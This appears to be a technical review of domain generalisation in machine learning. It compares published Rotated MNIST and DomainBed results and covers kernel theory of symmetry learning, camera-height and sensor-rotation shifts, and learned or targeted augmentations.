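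Differences in implementation can change accuracy by much more than any of these gains. CCSA, which pulls together the internal features of same-class images from different domains, averages 89.1%. Wang and colleagues trained the same network architecture without a term for this and reached 95.5%. Almost any competent method would therefore appear to gain about 6 points when compared with the published CCSA score.

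### DomainBed's 98.0%

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report an average of 98.0% for ERM, which ignores the domains. This is 0.8 points above DIVA's published score, but the two scores come from different tests, so the gap doesn't show that domain information is useless.

Five of DomainBed's domains hold about 58,300 images, and 80% of those images are used for training. That gives about 46,700 different training digits, compared with 1,000 in the usual version. The extra data makes DomainBed's version easier, but its test digits do not appear in training, which makes it harder. The scores suggest that the extra data has the larger effect, although the networks and the tuning also differ.

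Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz name four likely reasons for ERM's strong results across their datasets: a larger network, strong data augmentation, careful tuning and, for Rotated MNIST, the full set of digits. They used neither the larger network nor augmentation on Rotated MNIST, so only the tuning and the extra digits can explain ERM's score there. They add that their result does not refute earlier work, since the competing methods might also improve with a stronger implementation. DIVA and CrossGrad are not among the fourteen algorithms they ran.

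About three quarters of the improvement over Wang and colleagues' pooled training comes from the end angles, 0° and 75°, and the rest comes from 45°, where their score is unusually low. The error falls from 10.1% to 4.1% at 0° and from 8.9% to 3.6% at 75°, a reduction of about 60% in both cases. The two baselines are practically equal at 15°, 30° and 60°. The end angles probably improve because handwriting varies in slant, and among 46,700 digits, many more lean far enough to look like digits rotated just beyond the training range.

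The published DIVA scores also differ between sources. The first version of the DomainBed paper gives 93.5% at 0°, 93.0% at 75° and an average of 99.2% at the inner angles. The version published at ICLR 2021 gives 95.3%, 94.5% and 98.4% respectively in its main comparison, but keeps the older figures in a longer list in the appendix. Wang and colleagues also print the older figures, though all three copies may come from one source. Both sets average 97.2% across all angles, but DIVA seems to extrapolate better in the newer set, where its accuracy drops by 3.5 points from the inner angles to the ends, compared with 6.0 points in the older set.

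Comparisons within DomainBed are fair because every algorithm has the same data, network and number of trials for choosing settings. All fourteen algorithms score between 97.6% and 98.2% on Rotated MNIST. Adaptive Risk Minimization scores highest, 0.2 points above ERM. It estimates a summary of the domain from the images and gives the classifier that summary as an extra input, so it resembles a parameter-dependent classifier whose parameter is estimated from the images. Across all seven datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over ERM.

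The procedure for choosing settings can matter more than the algorithm. The scores above come from settings that did best on held-back images from the training domains. With leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, ERM falls only to 97.7%, but two other algorithms drop to about 94%, with standard errors of 3 points or more. In the first version of the study, an algorithm that trains features to hide the domain fell from 97.9% to 89.1% under the same change. When the researchers repeated the study for the later version, the same algorithm scored 97.6%. A single unlucky choice of settings can therefore produce a larger gap than that between DIVA and pooled training.

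### Why DomainBed forbids rotated copies

Adding training digits rotated to 0° or 75° could presumably raise the scores at those end angles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this "off-limits" on Rotated MNIST, as an example of "too much prior knowledge".

Whether a network should be allowed to train on digits rotated to the test angle depends on what the experiment is meant to establish. If a network trains on digits rotated to 75° and then does well at 75°, the result confirms that the rotation was useful information. There was little doubt about this, because Ghifary and colleagues made the 75° domain with that same rotation. The result would not show that the method can find the relation between domains when nobody supplies it, which it would need to do for scans that differ in unknown ways between four hospitals.

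Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider prior knowledge sensible for datasets of photographs, whose domains arise from natural processes, and they augment these images with crops, flips and colour changes. The rule therefore concerns what a benchmark score can prove, and practitioners can still use a known transformation in an application.

The line between acceptable and excessive prior knowledge is not sharp. Every convolutional network has some tolerance of shifts built in, and nobody counts this as cheating. A network equivariant to quarter turns never trains on rotated copies, but its design still includes part of the transformation that separates the domains. Choosing settings by how well a model extrapolates to 60°, as in the DIVA experiments, uses knowledge of the order of the angles. A fair report of a Rotated MNIST score would state which of these kinds of knowledge the method uses.

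The benchmark also leaves little room for prior knowledge to improve accuracy. If using the known rotation raised accuracy at the end angles to the level of the inner ones, DomainBed's ERM average would rise from 98.0% to 98.9%. On the usual version, the average for Wang and colleagues' pooled training would rise from 95.5% to 98.0%. So even perfect use of the formula would probably add between one and three points on average, and a method that did not beat ERM by more than a point might still have handled rotation perfectly.

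Knowing how domains are related can improve accuracy much more on ColoredMNIST than on rotated digits. In DomainBed's version of ColoredMNIST, the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time in two domains, but only 10% of the time in the third. When the third domain is held out, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz find that ERM scores 10.0% and all fourteen algorithms score between 9.8% and 10.5%, because the networks rely on colour. A designer who knew that colour was misleading could convert the images to grey, and a classifier that used only shape could approach 75%. That would be a gain of about 65 points in that domain, compared with about 3 points from knowing about rotation at the end angles in DomainBed.

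ERM reaches 98% on rotated digits partly because the shift is mild. The angle is unrelated to the label, so the training domains contain no shortcut that fails in the test domain. When such a shortcut exists, the same network and tuning procedure do not prevent ERM from relying on it.

### When pairs help

The results of the two experiments with known pairs seem to conflict on how useful the pairs are. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, networks with the alignment penalty scored 64.2% with pairs and 86.8% without them. Networks without the penalty scored 58.7% in both cases, so the pairs made a difference only with the penalty.

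The 28-point gain from the penalty without pairs is far larger than the half-point gain in Wang and colleagues' main comparison. Batch size explains at least part of the difference. The main comparison used 250 images per batch, five of each class from every training domain, while the pairing experiment used 50, one of each class from every domain. The low baseline suggests that training with these small batches stopped well short of what the network could learn, and a penalty can appear very powerful when it compensates for poor training.

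Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result with pairs to overfitting, since the penalty had little left to correct between two rotated copies of the same digit. They did use true pairs for photographs corrupted by noise and blur. Predictions for two versions of the same photograph differed widely, and they report that the penalty could improve accuracy in this case.

Mahajan and colleagues' results on 0° and 90° fit this account, although their method compares internal features instead of predictions. True pairs raised accuracy over ERM by 3.0 points with five training angles, 13.5 points with three, and 20.7 points with only 30° and 45°. Knowing which images belong together helped most when the training angles covered the least of the range. Similarly, because Rotated MNIST has domains every 15°, a network can already learn most of what it needs about the angles in between, which limits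 what any prior knowledge can add.

### An upright digit missing from one class

A network may score well at a held-out angle between the training angles because it has learned what each digit looks like at nearby angles, rather than because it has learned about rotation. Perin and Deny's experiment separates these explanations by leaving out one angle for one class.

When 5 was the left-out class, for example, all upright 5s went into a special test set. The remaining images were split at random, 90% for training and 10% for an ordinary test. This procedure was repeated for each of the ten digits.

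A network that handled rotation the same way for every digit should do well on the special test. It has trained on the nine other digits at every angle, including upright. It has also trained on most of the rotated copies of the 5s in the test, because the data were split by image rather than by handwritten original.

With eight angles around the full circle, the fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks all scored nearly as well on the ordinary test as on the training data, and did much worse only on the upright digits left out of training. Long training runs produced no *grokking*, a delayed generalisation seen in other tasks. But with enough angles, all three networks succeeded on the upright digits too.

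This pattern suggests that the networks interpolate. With eight angles, the 5s nearest to an upright 5 are rotated by 45° in either direction. With 24 angles, they are rotated by 15°, the same spacing as in Rotated MNIST, where networks also do well on inner angles. In both cases, nearby images of the same digit are enough for networks to do well.

The network may also mistake the missing class for another digit it has seen at the same angle. In this experiment, it trains on upright 3s, 6s and 8s but no upright 5s, and an upright 5 may well look more like an upright 3 than like a 5 turned by 45°. Rotated MNIST does not have this problem, because every digit is missing at the hidden angle.

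### The kernel explanation

Perin and Deny explain the failure with a mathematical model of very wide networks. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, training it becomes equivalent to *kernel regression*. This method predicts the label of a new image from its similarity to each training image:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i)$$

The *kernel* $k$ measures similarity and depends only on the network's architecture. The weights $\alpha_i$ make the predictions match the training labels exactly.

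Consider two digits from different classes, each at $N$ angles. One digit has the label $+1$ and the other $-1$. Arrange the $2N$ images in a circle so that the digits alternate, remove one image and predict its label from the rest. Let $K$ be the table of similarities between all $2N$ images. If each similarity depends only on how many places apart two images are in the circle, the prediction error is

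$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle \lambda^{-1} \rangle}$$

The $\lambda$s are the eigenvalues of $K$. Each one measures how strongly the kernel represents one pattern of labels around the circle. The eigenvalue $\lambda_N$ belongs to the pattern that switches sign at every step, and the angle brackets denote an average over all the eigenvalues.

The formula follows from a standard result on leaving out one point $j$:

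$$y_j - f_{-j}(x_j) = \frac{(K^{-1}y)_j}{(K^{-1})_{jj}}$$

Here $f_{-j}$ is the prediction made without that point. The true labels alternate, so they form the pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda_N$, and the numerator equals $y_j/\lambda_N$. In a table with this circular structure, every diagonal entry of $K^{-1}$ equals $\langle \lambda^{-1} \rangle$. The ratio is therefore $y_j\,\varepsilon$, and the prediction is $y_j(1-\varepsilon)$, which has the correct sign only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1.

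The smallest case has a 4 and a 7, each upright and upside down. Let every image have similarity 1 to itself, $a$ to the same digit in the other orientation, and $b$ to either image of the other digit. The eigenvalues of the similarity matrix are $1+a+2b$, $1-a$ (twice) and $\lambda_N = 1+a-2b$. The table shows the prediction for a missing upright 4 whose correct label is $+1$.

| Similarity to the same digit, $a$ | Similarity to the other digit, $b$ | Error, $\varepsilon$ | Prediction |
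|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.51 | −1.51 (wrong) |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.57 | +0.43 (right) |

In the first row, the upright 4 resembles the 7s more than it resembles the upside-down 4, so the regression labels it a 7. Both 7s are in the training data with the same label, which could have shown that turning a digit over leaves its label unchanged. But kernel regression only adds up similarities, so it has no step that transfers this fact from the 7 to the 4.

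According to the formula, making the two digits less alike also improves generalisation, because it raises $\lambda_N$ and so lowers the error. Adding more angles lowers the error too. It brings the copies of each digit closer together, which makes some of the other eigenvalues very small and raises the average in the denominator. Building in the symmetry has an even stronger effect. For a kernel that ignores half turns, $a$ approaches 1, the eigenvalue $1-a$ approaches 0 and the error vanishes, provided the two digits remain distinguishable.

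Real digits do not satisfy the formula's assumption exactly, because the rotated copies of a 4 and a 7 are not evenly interleaved. Perin and Deny average the similarities to impose the circular structure, though they acknowledge that nothing justifies this in advance. They compare the formula with the exact kernel prediction for many pairs of MNIST digits. The two agree closely for fully connected networks, and the agreement holds qualitatively for ordinary trained networks of finite width. It does not hold for a convolutional network that averages its features over all positions at the end, because the approximations are too crude in that case.

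The infinite-width model also keeps the kernel fixed, whereas the similarities inside a real network change during training, especially in the first few passes through the data. A network could in principle learn a kernel that treats rotated copies as alike, but the three architectures showed no sign of doing so on these digits. Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks lack a mechanism for learning symmetries that aren't built into them. Their evidence covers standard supervised training on small images, and they leave open whether other architectures or training procedures could do better.

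It is therefore risky for a designer who does not know $G$ to rely on a few rotated domains to teach a network the general rule. The network may do well between closely spaced training angles but fail across a wider gap or on a class with fewer training angles.

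## Why the relation between domains is rarely known in practice

The domains in Rotated MNIST are related by a known formula. Most datasets, however, come from hospitals, photographers or satellites, and their domains were not made by transforming one another. Wang and colleagues write that specific knowledge of how domains are related will "simply not be available" in most realistic cases. Robey and colleagues, whose theory depends on $G$, write that in the vast majority of practical settings the transformation "is not known a priori and cannot be represented by concise mathematical expressions".

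Neither paper surveys applications. Wang and colleagues contrast Rotated MNIST with a set of photographs, and Robey and colleagues give one main example, a set of cancer images. Their claim that the relation is rarely known is plausible, but there are several different obstacles to knowing it, and better record-keeping would remove only some of them. The relation is sometimes known, mostly where physics or a measuring instrument determines it.

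### Domains that are only names

The photographs come from VLCS, which combines four collections, each a separate domain: Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09 and PASCAL VOC 2007. Wang and colleagues note that these domains have no order. The domains also have no numerical positions, and the photographs are not matched in pairs across collections.

Test scores do not reveal the missing order among the domains. In the results Robey and colleagues report, ERM scores 98.0% when Caltech101 is the hidden domain and 62.6% when LabelMe is. LabelMe is evidently harder, but the gap does not show how to turn a Caltech101 photograph into a LabelMe one.

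Camelyon17, the cancer dataset, comes closer to having a transformation. It consists of microscope images of tissue, and each domain is a hospital. A laboratory could in principle produce nearly matching images by staining and scanning neighbouring slices of the same tissue the way two different hospitals would. Robey and colleagues say that the hospitals' images differ in colour, brightness and contrast, and that a formula for these differences would be very hard to obtain.

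Part of the problem is that the domain label identifies only the hospital, not the staining time or scanner model, which the hospital could log. Numbering the hospitals does not help, because hospital 4 is not between hospitals 3 and 5 in any useful sense. Even with a complete log, the designer would need a model of the dye and the scanner to work out how each pixel changes. Researchers instead approximate the change with colour augmentation or learn it from images.

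### Several causes at once

Satellite images often have better records, since the operator knows where and when the satellite took each one. FMoW-WILDS, another dataset that Robey and colleagues use, groups such images by region and year. But images from different regions and years can differ in many ways at once. Cai and colleagues give the examples of climate, which affects the extent and colour of vegetation, and economic development, which affects roads and land use.

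If two causes always change together in the training data, a learner cannot separate their effects. Suppose that going from summer to winter changes one of a classifier's weights by $a$, and going from countryside to city changes it by $b$. If the training domains are the countryside in summer and the city in winter, the learner can estimate only the sum $a + b$, but adapting the classifier to the countryside in winter requires $a$ alone. A third domain, the city in summer, would let the learner work out $a$ if the effects add up. If they interact, for example because snow hides country roads but not cleared city streets, the learner needs data from all four combinations, and ten causes with two values each have 1,024 combinations.

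Cai and colleagues prove that a classifier's weights form a smooth surface, with one dimension for each number in the domain's descriptor, assuming that the descriptor leaves out no cause and has no redundant numbers. They acknowledge that the numbers available are often noisy, incomplete or misaligned with the real causes. Average income, for instance, is only a rough proxy for development. Even an exact income figure for each region does not determine which pixels a program should redraw.

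### Changes that the input does not determine

Sometimes the designer knows exactly what changed but still cannot compute the new input from the old one. *CHARM3R* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studies detectors that locate objects in three dimensions from a single image. Most training images come from cameras at the height of a passenger car, but the detector may have to work on a truck or a small delivery robot.

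For a level camera with a focal length of $f$ pixels, raising the camera by $\Delta H$ metres moves a point at depth $z$ down the image by

$$\frac{f\,\Delta H}{z}$$

pixels. With $f = 1{,}000$ and a rise of 0.76 m, a point 10 m away moves by 76 pixels and a point 40 m away by 19. Each pixel needs its own shift, and a single image does not record the depths. Kumar and colleagues point out that existing networks designed for changes of perspective handle only one transformation per image.

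As with the cup photographed from above, the image taken from 1.5 m also lacks parts of the view from 2.3 m, such as the roof of a van or a car behind it. Two streets can look identical from 1.5 m and different from 2.3 m, and no function of the lower image can return both of the higher ones. If $x$ were a complete three-dimensional model of the street, ordinary computer graphics could compute $G$.

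### Labels, class proportions and future domains

A correct map between images is not enough if the mix of classes changes, which Wang and colleagues call *prior shift*. Suppose a pattern of cells is three times as common in tumours as in healthy tissue. At a hospital where half the samples are tumours, a sample with this pattern is a tumour with probability 75%. At a screening centre where only 10% are tumours, the probability is

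$$\frac{0.1 \times 3}{0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 1} = 25\%$$

The best answer changes from "tumour" to "healthy", although tumours and healthy tissue each look the same in both places. Premises 1 and 2 together rule this case out, because they imply that every domain has the same class proportions.

Aligning predictions across domains cannot handle the prior shift in this example, although Wang and colleagues argue that it can handle prior shift. A classifier that gives the pattern the same label in both places gives the less likely label in one of them. A designer who knows the new tumour rate can correct the probabilities, but that rate is prior knowledge separate from $G$.

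The meaning of a label can also differ between domains. If one hospital's pathologists count very small clusters of cancer cells as tumours and another's do not, the same image can have different correct labels, and no transformation of the image can resolve that disagreement.

Finally, the designer may know the kind of transformation but not the range of values it will take in use. Kumar and colleagues note that training on artificial images from other camera heights works less well if the eventual height is unknown during training or outside the range of those images. A manufacturer may not know which vehicles will carry its camera in three years. The problem is worse for hospitals, because their next scanner may not exist yet.

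### Where physics supplies the relation

Molecules are the clearest exception. Rotating an isolated molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms in the same way. The designer knows the transformation, its full range and its effect on the predicted quantity, though some datasets store molecules in preferred orientations.

Orientation is similarly well understood in some images. A tissue slice can lie at any angle on a microscope slide without affecting the diagnosis. An aircraft's instruments record its heading, so a program can rotate an aerial photograph to put north at the top.

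However, domains may differ in ways that a known symmetry does not describe. Tissue presumably lies at all angles in every hospital's images, so a classifier that is completely unaffected by rotation can still fail on an unfamiliar stain. Rotation also does not turn one family of chemical compounds into another. In these cases, knowing the symmetry reduces the training data needed but does not account for the difference between domains. Changes in camera height and sensor orientation are more direct tests, because the known transformation is the difference between training and use.

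### Known camera height

Real datasets almost never include several camera heights, so Kumar and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA. They trained detectors on 25,000 images taken at car height in one simulated town, then tested them on 5,000 images from another town, with the camera up to 0.70 m lower or 0.76 m higher. The table shows average precision, a score out of 100, for the detector GUP Net. A detection counts only if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least 70%.

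| Method | 0.70 m lower | Car height | 0.76 m higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 9.5 | 53.8 | 7.2 |
| Test image shifted to car height | 10.8 | 53.8 | 12.3 |
| CHARM3R | 19.5 | 55.7 | 27.3 |
| Detector trained at the test height | 71.0 | 53.8 | 62.3 |

The second method treats every object as equally far away, which turns the change of height into a single transformation of the image. It recovers very little, even with the distance tuned for the dataset.

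CHARM3R instead uses the known height to calculate depth. If an object touches a flat road at image row $v_b$, and the horizon is at row $v_0$, its depth is

$$z = \frac{f H}{v_b - v_0}$$

where $H$ is the height of the camera. With $f = 1{,}000$ and $H = 1.5$ m, an object 20 m away touches the road 75 rows below the horizon. From 2.26 m, it does so 113 rows below, and the formula again gives 20 m. A detector that had learned only the car-height rule would read 113 rows as about 13 m. The ordinary detector's real error is much smaller, an average of 0.63 m too near, probably because it also uses cues such as the object's apparent size.

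CHARM3R averages this calculated depth with the network's own estimate. Kumar and colleagues argue that the two errors cancel, since the calculated depth is too large when the camera is higher. Their proof of this is doubtful because it treats $\Delta H/z$ as negligible beside $(v_b - v_0)/f$, which equals $H/z$ and is of similar size. If both terms are kept, the calculated depth is exactly right at every height, as in the example.

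Their measurements nevertheless show the opposite error. A detector that relied on the calculated depth alone placed objects 0.55 m too far away at the greater height, probably because the network mislocates the point where the object touches the road and so gives the formula a wrong $v_b$.

Averaging removes nearly all of the mean depth error. But in average precision, CHARM3R closes only about a sixth of the gap to a detector trained at the lower height, and just over a third of the gap to one trained at the greater height. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, acknowledges that CHARM3R does not fully solve the problem. The results come only from simulation.

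### Motion sensors worn differently

Watches and strap-on sensors recognise activities from an accelerometer and a gyroscope, each of which gives three readings, one for each of the device's own axes. If a person straps the sensor back on at a different angle, the same movement produces different readings. We know from mechanics that the two sets of readings are related by a three-dimensional rotation, but usually nobody records the sensor's angle.

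In *Rotation-Invariant Multi-IMU Activity Recognition under Independent Per-Location Orientation Shifts*, Baek, Chai and colleagues (2026) built TRI-HAR, a network that is invariant to such rotations. It computes invariant features for each sensor separately, then combines them. They tested it on people not in the training data, after applying a different random rotation to each sensor's data. The table gives macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights all activities equally. Each column for other networks shows the best of five.

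| Dataset | Other networks, original angles | Other networks, rotated | Other networks with augmentation, rotated | TRI-HAR, original or rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAMAP2 | 82.1 | 31.6 | 80.0 | 83.6 |
| DSADS | 83.2 | 30.6 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| Opportunity | 42.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 38.1 |
| RealDISP | 88.5 | 53.4 | 88.4 | 91.9 |

TRI-HAR scores the same in both conditions by design. It beats augmentation by about 3 to 4.5 points, a modest lead given that scores vary by roughly 4 to 8 points between groups of test subjects. Most of the benefit comes from using the rotation at all, whether through augmentation or TRI-HAR.

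The designer also has to know that the sensors turn independently. Baek and colleagues tested a version of TRI-HAR that combines the sensors before making the features invariant, so it can cancel only a rotation that all sensors share. This version lost 17 to 51 points when each sensor had its own rotation.

In a more realistic test on RealDISP, an instructor physically moved and turned the sensors. TRI-HAR scored about 85, against 78.5 for the best network with augmentation. This test does not isolate the effect of rotation, because the sensors also changed position on the body.

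Tang (2026), in *REFIT*, separates these kinds of change. The method leaves a trained classifier as it is and corrects the sensor's axes before classification. For an acceleration $a$ and a rate of rotation $\omega$, a change of axes $A$ gives

$$\tilde a = A\,a, \qquad \tilde\omega = \det(A)\, A\,\omega$$

The determinant $\det(A)$ is 1 for a rotation and −1 for a mirror image. Moving a watch to the other wrist roughly mirrors its motion. If the mirror reverses the $y$ axis, the accelerometer's $y$ reading changes sign, and so do the gyroscope's $x$ and $z$ readings.

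REFIT tries all 48 ways of reordering and reversing the three axes. It keeps the one that makes the new wearer's readings best match the training data in average acceleration, which mostly reflects gravity, and in how the readings vary together. Because REFIT uses unlabelled data from the new wearer, it is a form of domain adaptation rather than strict domain generalisation.

Tang tested the correction on 2,202 real changes in sensor placement from 65 people who were not in the training data. Tang counted a change as recovered if accuracy after the correction came within 10 percentage points of the accuracy with the sensor in its proper place.

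| Change of placement | Recovered | Accuracy without axis correction | Accuracy with axis correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other side of the body | 84.2% | 61.0% | 81.5% |
| Same place, re-attached | 70.9% | 69.5% | 75.4% |
| Different part of the body | 1.4% | 25.7% | 27.4% |

The middle row makes the correction look more effective than it was, since many of those sensors had probably not rotated much. The last row shows the limit of the known relation, because a wrist and an ankle move differently and no change of axes can convert one signal into the other.

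A physically correct transformation can still lower accuracy if it assumes the wrong axis convention, because devices differ in how their axes are oriented inside the case. On the FORTH-TRACE dataset, a fixed mirror that suited the other datasets reversed the wrong axes and lowered accuracy from 44.0% to 36.3%. Searching all 48 options raised accuracy to 58.5%.

### Questions to ask before relying on a relation

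1. Is the domain label a measurement, such as an angle or a camera height, or only a name? If it is a name, can anyone look up the measurements behind it?
2. Can a program compute the new input from the old one alone? To check, record a few of the same objects in two domains, transform one set and compare it with the other.
3. Does anything else change? Undo the known transformation in the training domains, then train a classifier to tell the domains apart. If it succeeds, something else may differ, although it may also have detected harmless traces of the processing, such as blur.
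4. Do the labels mean the same thing everywhere, and are the classes equally common? The people who assigned the labels can answer the first part, and a count for each training domain helps with the second.
5. Which values could occur in use, and will the value be available for each input? Without it, a program cannot simply undo the change.
6. Do the signs, units and axes match the actual device? For an accelerometer, laying it flat and checking which axis registers gravity catches some mistakes.
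7. Will anyone notice if the relation fails? Tang estimated accuracy from the classifier's confidence after the correction, without labels. In an exploratory analysis, a simple threshold on this estimate kept 85% of the recovered cases and rejected 95% of the others.

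## Learned transformations and expert knowledge as substitutes

When nobody can write down $G(x, e)$, a designer can train a network to imitate the differences between the training domains, ask an expert which input features to vary, search the data for a symmetry, or start from a model already trained on hundreds of millions of images. Any of these might improve accuracy on an unseen domain, but none gives the guarantee that a correct formula does.

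### Learning the transformation with MUNIT

Robey and colleagues learn an approximate $G$ with MUNIT, a network that redraws an image from one collection in the style of another. It trains on images from the training domains and needs neither labels nor pairs of images that show the same object. To make a new version of an image, the program takes three steps:

1. An encoder splits the image into its content, such as the arrangement of cells in a tissue sample, and a code for its domain, such as the colours of the stain.
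2. The program discards the code and draws a new one at random from a Gaussian distribution.
3. A decoder draws an image from the old content and the new code.

Training then limits how much the classifier's predictions can differ between the original image and the redrawn one, just as Robey and colleagues limit the difference between an original image and a rotated one when the transformation is known.

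MUNIT has to produce varied outputs for each input, which stops it from returning the image unchanged. However, because its style code is not a measurement like an angle, a designer cannot look up the code for a hospital that supplied no images, as they could use a formula to turn a digit to exactly 75°.

The table gives Robey and colleagues' average accuracies on hidden domains, in per cent. PACS consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object.

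| Dataset | ERM | Best other baseline | Learned transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 36.7 | 40.7 (DANN) | 68.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 73.3 | 62.1 (ARM) | 94.8 |
| FMoW | 51.3 | 51.1 (IRM) | 52.3 |
| PACS | 83.0 | 83.7 (MTL) | 85.6 |

DANN trains features to make the domain hard to identify, and IRM searches for features that predict the label in the same way in every domain. MTL and ARM (Adaptive Risk Minimization) give the classifier a summary of the domain as an extra input.

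ColoredMNIST violates the method's assumptions, but it is an easy case for a learned transformation. The training domains contain both colours for each label, so MUNIT can learn to recolour any digit. The hidden domain contains the same colours in different proportions. In the domain where colour is most misleading, the best baseline, IRM, scores 23.1%, about 40 points below the learned transformation.

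The gain of more than 20 points on Camelyon17 is more impressive, because the hospitals differ in ways that nobody designed. Its exact size is uncertain, since ERM's accuracy has a reported spread of 9.9 points. Robey and colleagues attribute the gain to MUNIT's ability to vary colour and brightness. They also replaced MUNIT with ordinary augmentations, such as random changes of brightness and contrast, in the same training procedure. These did well too, though MUNIT did best, so part of the gain probably comes from enforcing invariance to colour changes of any kind.

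On FMoW, the gain over ERM is one point, and each score has a reported spread of about half a point. Redrawing a satellite image in another style probably changes little in the layout of its roads and buildings, which also differs between regions.

Almost all of the average gain on PACS comes from sketches, where accuracy rises from ERM's 74.8% to 85.2%. On paintings, accuracy falls from 83.2% to 80.6%. MUNIT was not trained on sketches when they were the hidden domain, so a learned transformation can help even if it never produces anything like the test images. Varying colour and texture probably makes the classifier rely on outlines, which sketches keep.

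### Whether a learned transformation reaches an unseen domain

Robey and colleagues acknowledge that their learned models cannot be expected to capture everything that varies in unseen domains. The disagreement rate $\delta_e$ shows what is missing. Let $\hat G$ be the learned transformation, with the code that comes closest to the hidden domain $e$. If a classifier's answer changes between $X$ and $G(X,e)$, then it changes either between $X$ and $\hat G(X,e)$ or between $\hat G(X,e)$ and $G(X,e)$, so

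$$\delta_e \le P\big(f(\hat G(X,e)) \neq f(X)\big) + P\big(f(G(X,e)) \neq f(\hat G(X,e))\big)$$

The designer can estimate the first probability by redrawing images and counting how often the classifier's answer changes. Measuring the second means comparing redrawn images with true ones from the hidden domain, which requires either the real $G$ or data from that domain. A classifier could be invariant to everything MUNIT generates and still fail on images from a new hospital.

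A learned transformation is more likely to help with interpolation than with extrapolation. Suppose 75° is the held-out angle in Rotated MNIST. MUNIT learns to generate images that resemble those from the training domains, so training would penalise a digit generated at 75°. The classifier would become invariant to rotations between 0° and 60° but learn little about 75°. If 30° were held out instead, MUNIT might generate a digit at about 30° from a code between those for 15° and 45°.

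Learning without labels can also violate Premise 2, that the transformation preserves the label. If one hospital supplied mostly tumour samples, MUNIT might treat tumour-like patterns as part of that hospital's style and add them to images of healthy tissue. The classifier would then learn to ignore the patterns it needs to detect tumours.

### Four kinds of feature

An expert who cannot write down $G$ may still know which differences between domains are irrelevant to the label. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) shows how to use this knowledge. It sorts the features of an input by whether they vary with the domain and whether they help predict the label across all domains. One of its datasets, iWildCam, contains photographs from fixed wildlife cameras, and each camera is a domain.

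| | Varies with the domain | Does not vary with the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to predict the label | Robust: the habitat around the camera | Object: the animal itself |
| Does not help | Spurious: the exact number of trees in view | Noise: the direction the animal faces |

Habitat helps identify an animal because wild elephants live in Kenya but not in Guatemala, and because many of the animals are blurred or partly hidden. A classifier that ignores the camera's location discards this evidence. Premises 1 and 2 exclude such cases, since the mix of animals differs between cameras.

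Generic augmentation, such as flipping the image, randomises only the noise. Domain-invariant augmentation randomises both the robust and the spurious features, while *targeted augmentation* randomises the spurious features and keeps the robust ones.

### Why more images do not replace more domains

Gao and colleagues compare the three types in a linear regression problem. Each domain $d$ has $p_{\mathrm{dom}}$ attributes. Of these, $p_{\mathrm{robust}}$ affect the target and the rest are spurious. The attributes vary between domains with variance $\tau^2$, and each example shows them with added noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The target is

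$$y = \beta_{\mathrm{obj}} \cdot x_{\mathrm{obj}} + \beta_{\mathrm{robust}} \cdot \mu^{(d)}_{\mathrm{robust}} + \text{noise}$$

where $x_{\mathrm{obj}}$ holds the object features and $\mu^{(d)}_{\mathrm{robust}}$ the robust attributes of the domain. The learner has unlimited examples from each of $D$ training domains, and the test domains come from the same distribution as the training domains.

A learner cannot tell which attributes matter from only a few domains, even with unlimited examples from each. With three cameras, for example, the number of trees in view may be enough to identify the camera, and therefore which animals are common there. The learner can then use the number of trees instead of the habitat without losing accuracy on those cameras. Photographs from a fourth camera might expose the mistake.

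Let $\gamma^2 = \tau^2/\sigma^2$ and

$$B = \frac{\tau^2\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}\,\|\beta_{\mathrm{robust}}\|^2$$

Gao and colleagues calculate the expected squared error on new domains, beyond that of the best possible linear predictor:

| Augmentation | Expected excess error |
|---|---|
| None or generic | At least $B\,(1 - D/p_{\mathrm{dom}})$, if $D < p_{\mathrm{dom}}$ |
| Domain-invariant | Exactly $B$, for any $D$ |
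| Targeted | At most $B\left(\dfrac{1}{D} + \dfrac{2\,(p_{\mathrm{robust}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\mathrm{robust}})}{D\,(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\right)$, for large enough $D$ |

Here $r$ is any number between 0 and 1, and a larger $r$ requires more domains. The domain-invariant predictor never improves, because it discards the robust attributes. Targeted augmentation makes the spurious attributes useless for prediction, so only $p_{\mathrm{robust}}$ attributes remain to be learned from the available domains.

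In their simulations, Gao and colleagues use 5 robust attributes, 500 spurious ones and $\gamma^2 = 10$. With 250 domains, the excess error is at least $0.50B$ without augmentation and, taking $r = 0.3$, at most about $0.034B$ with targeted augmentation, which is roughly 15 times smaller. For these values, their theorem comparing the two guarantees an improvement only between 240 and 311 domains, but the simulations also show a large gap outside that range. When there are only 5,000 examples in total, generic augmentation also helps, because it stops the learner from memorising individual examples.

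The result covers only new domains of the same general kind as the training domains, not held-out rotation angles outside the training range.

### Targeted augmentation on real data

For each of three datasets, Gao and colleagues designed an augmentation from what experts know about it:

- For iWildCam, the program cuts out the animal and pastes it onto a background from another camera, but only from cameras that also recorded that species.
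- For Camelyon17, it varies the strength of the two dyes that laboratories use to stain tissue, leaving the shapes of the cells alone.
- For BirdCalls, a set of audio recordings in which each microphone is a domain, it pastes the call onto another recording from the same region. It also imitates changes in the microphone's volume setting.

The table gives scores on hidden domains. Camelyon17 uses accuracy, and the other two use macro-F1.

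| Dataset | Training domains | Best generic or domain-invariance method | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 243 cameras | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 3 hospitals | 75.3 | 90.5 |
| BirdCalls | 9 microphones | 31.8 | 37.8 |

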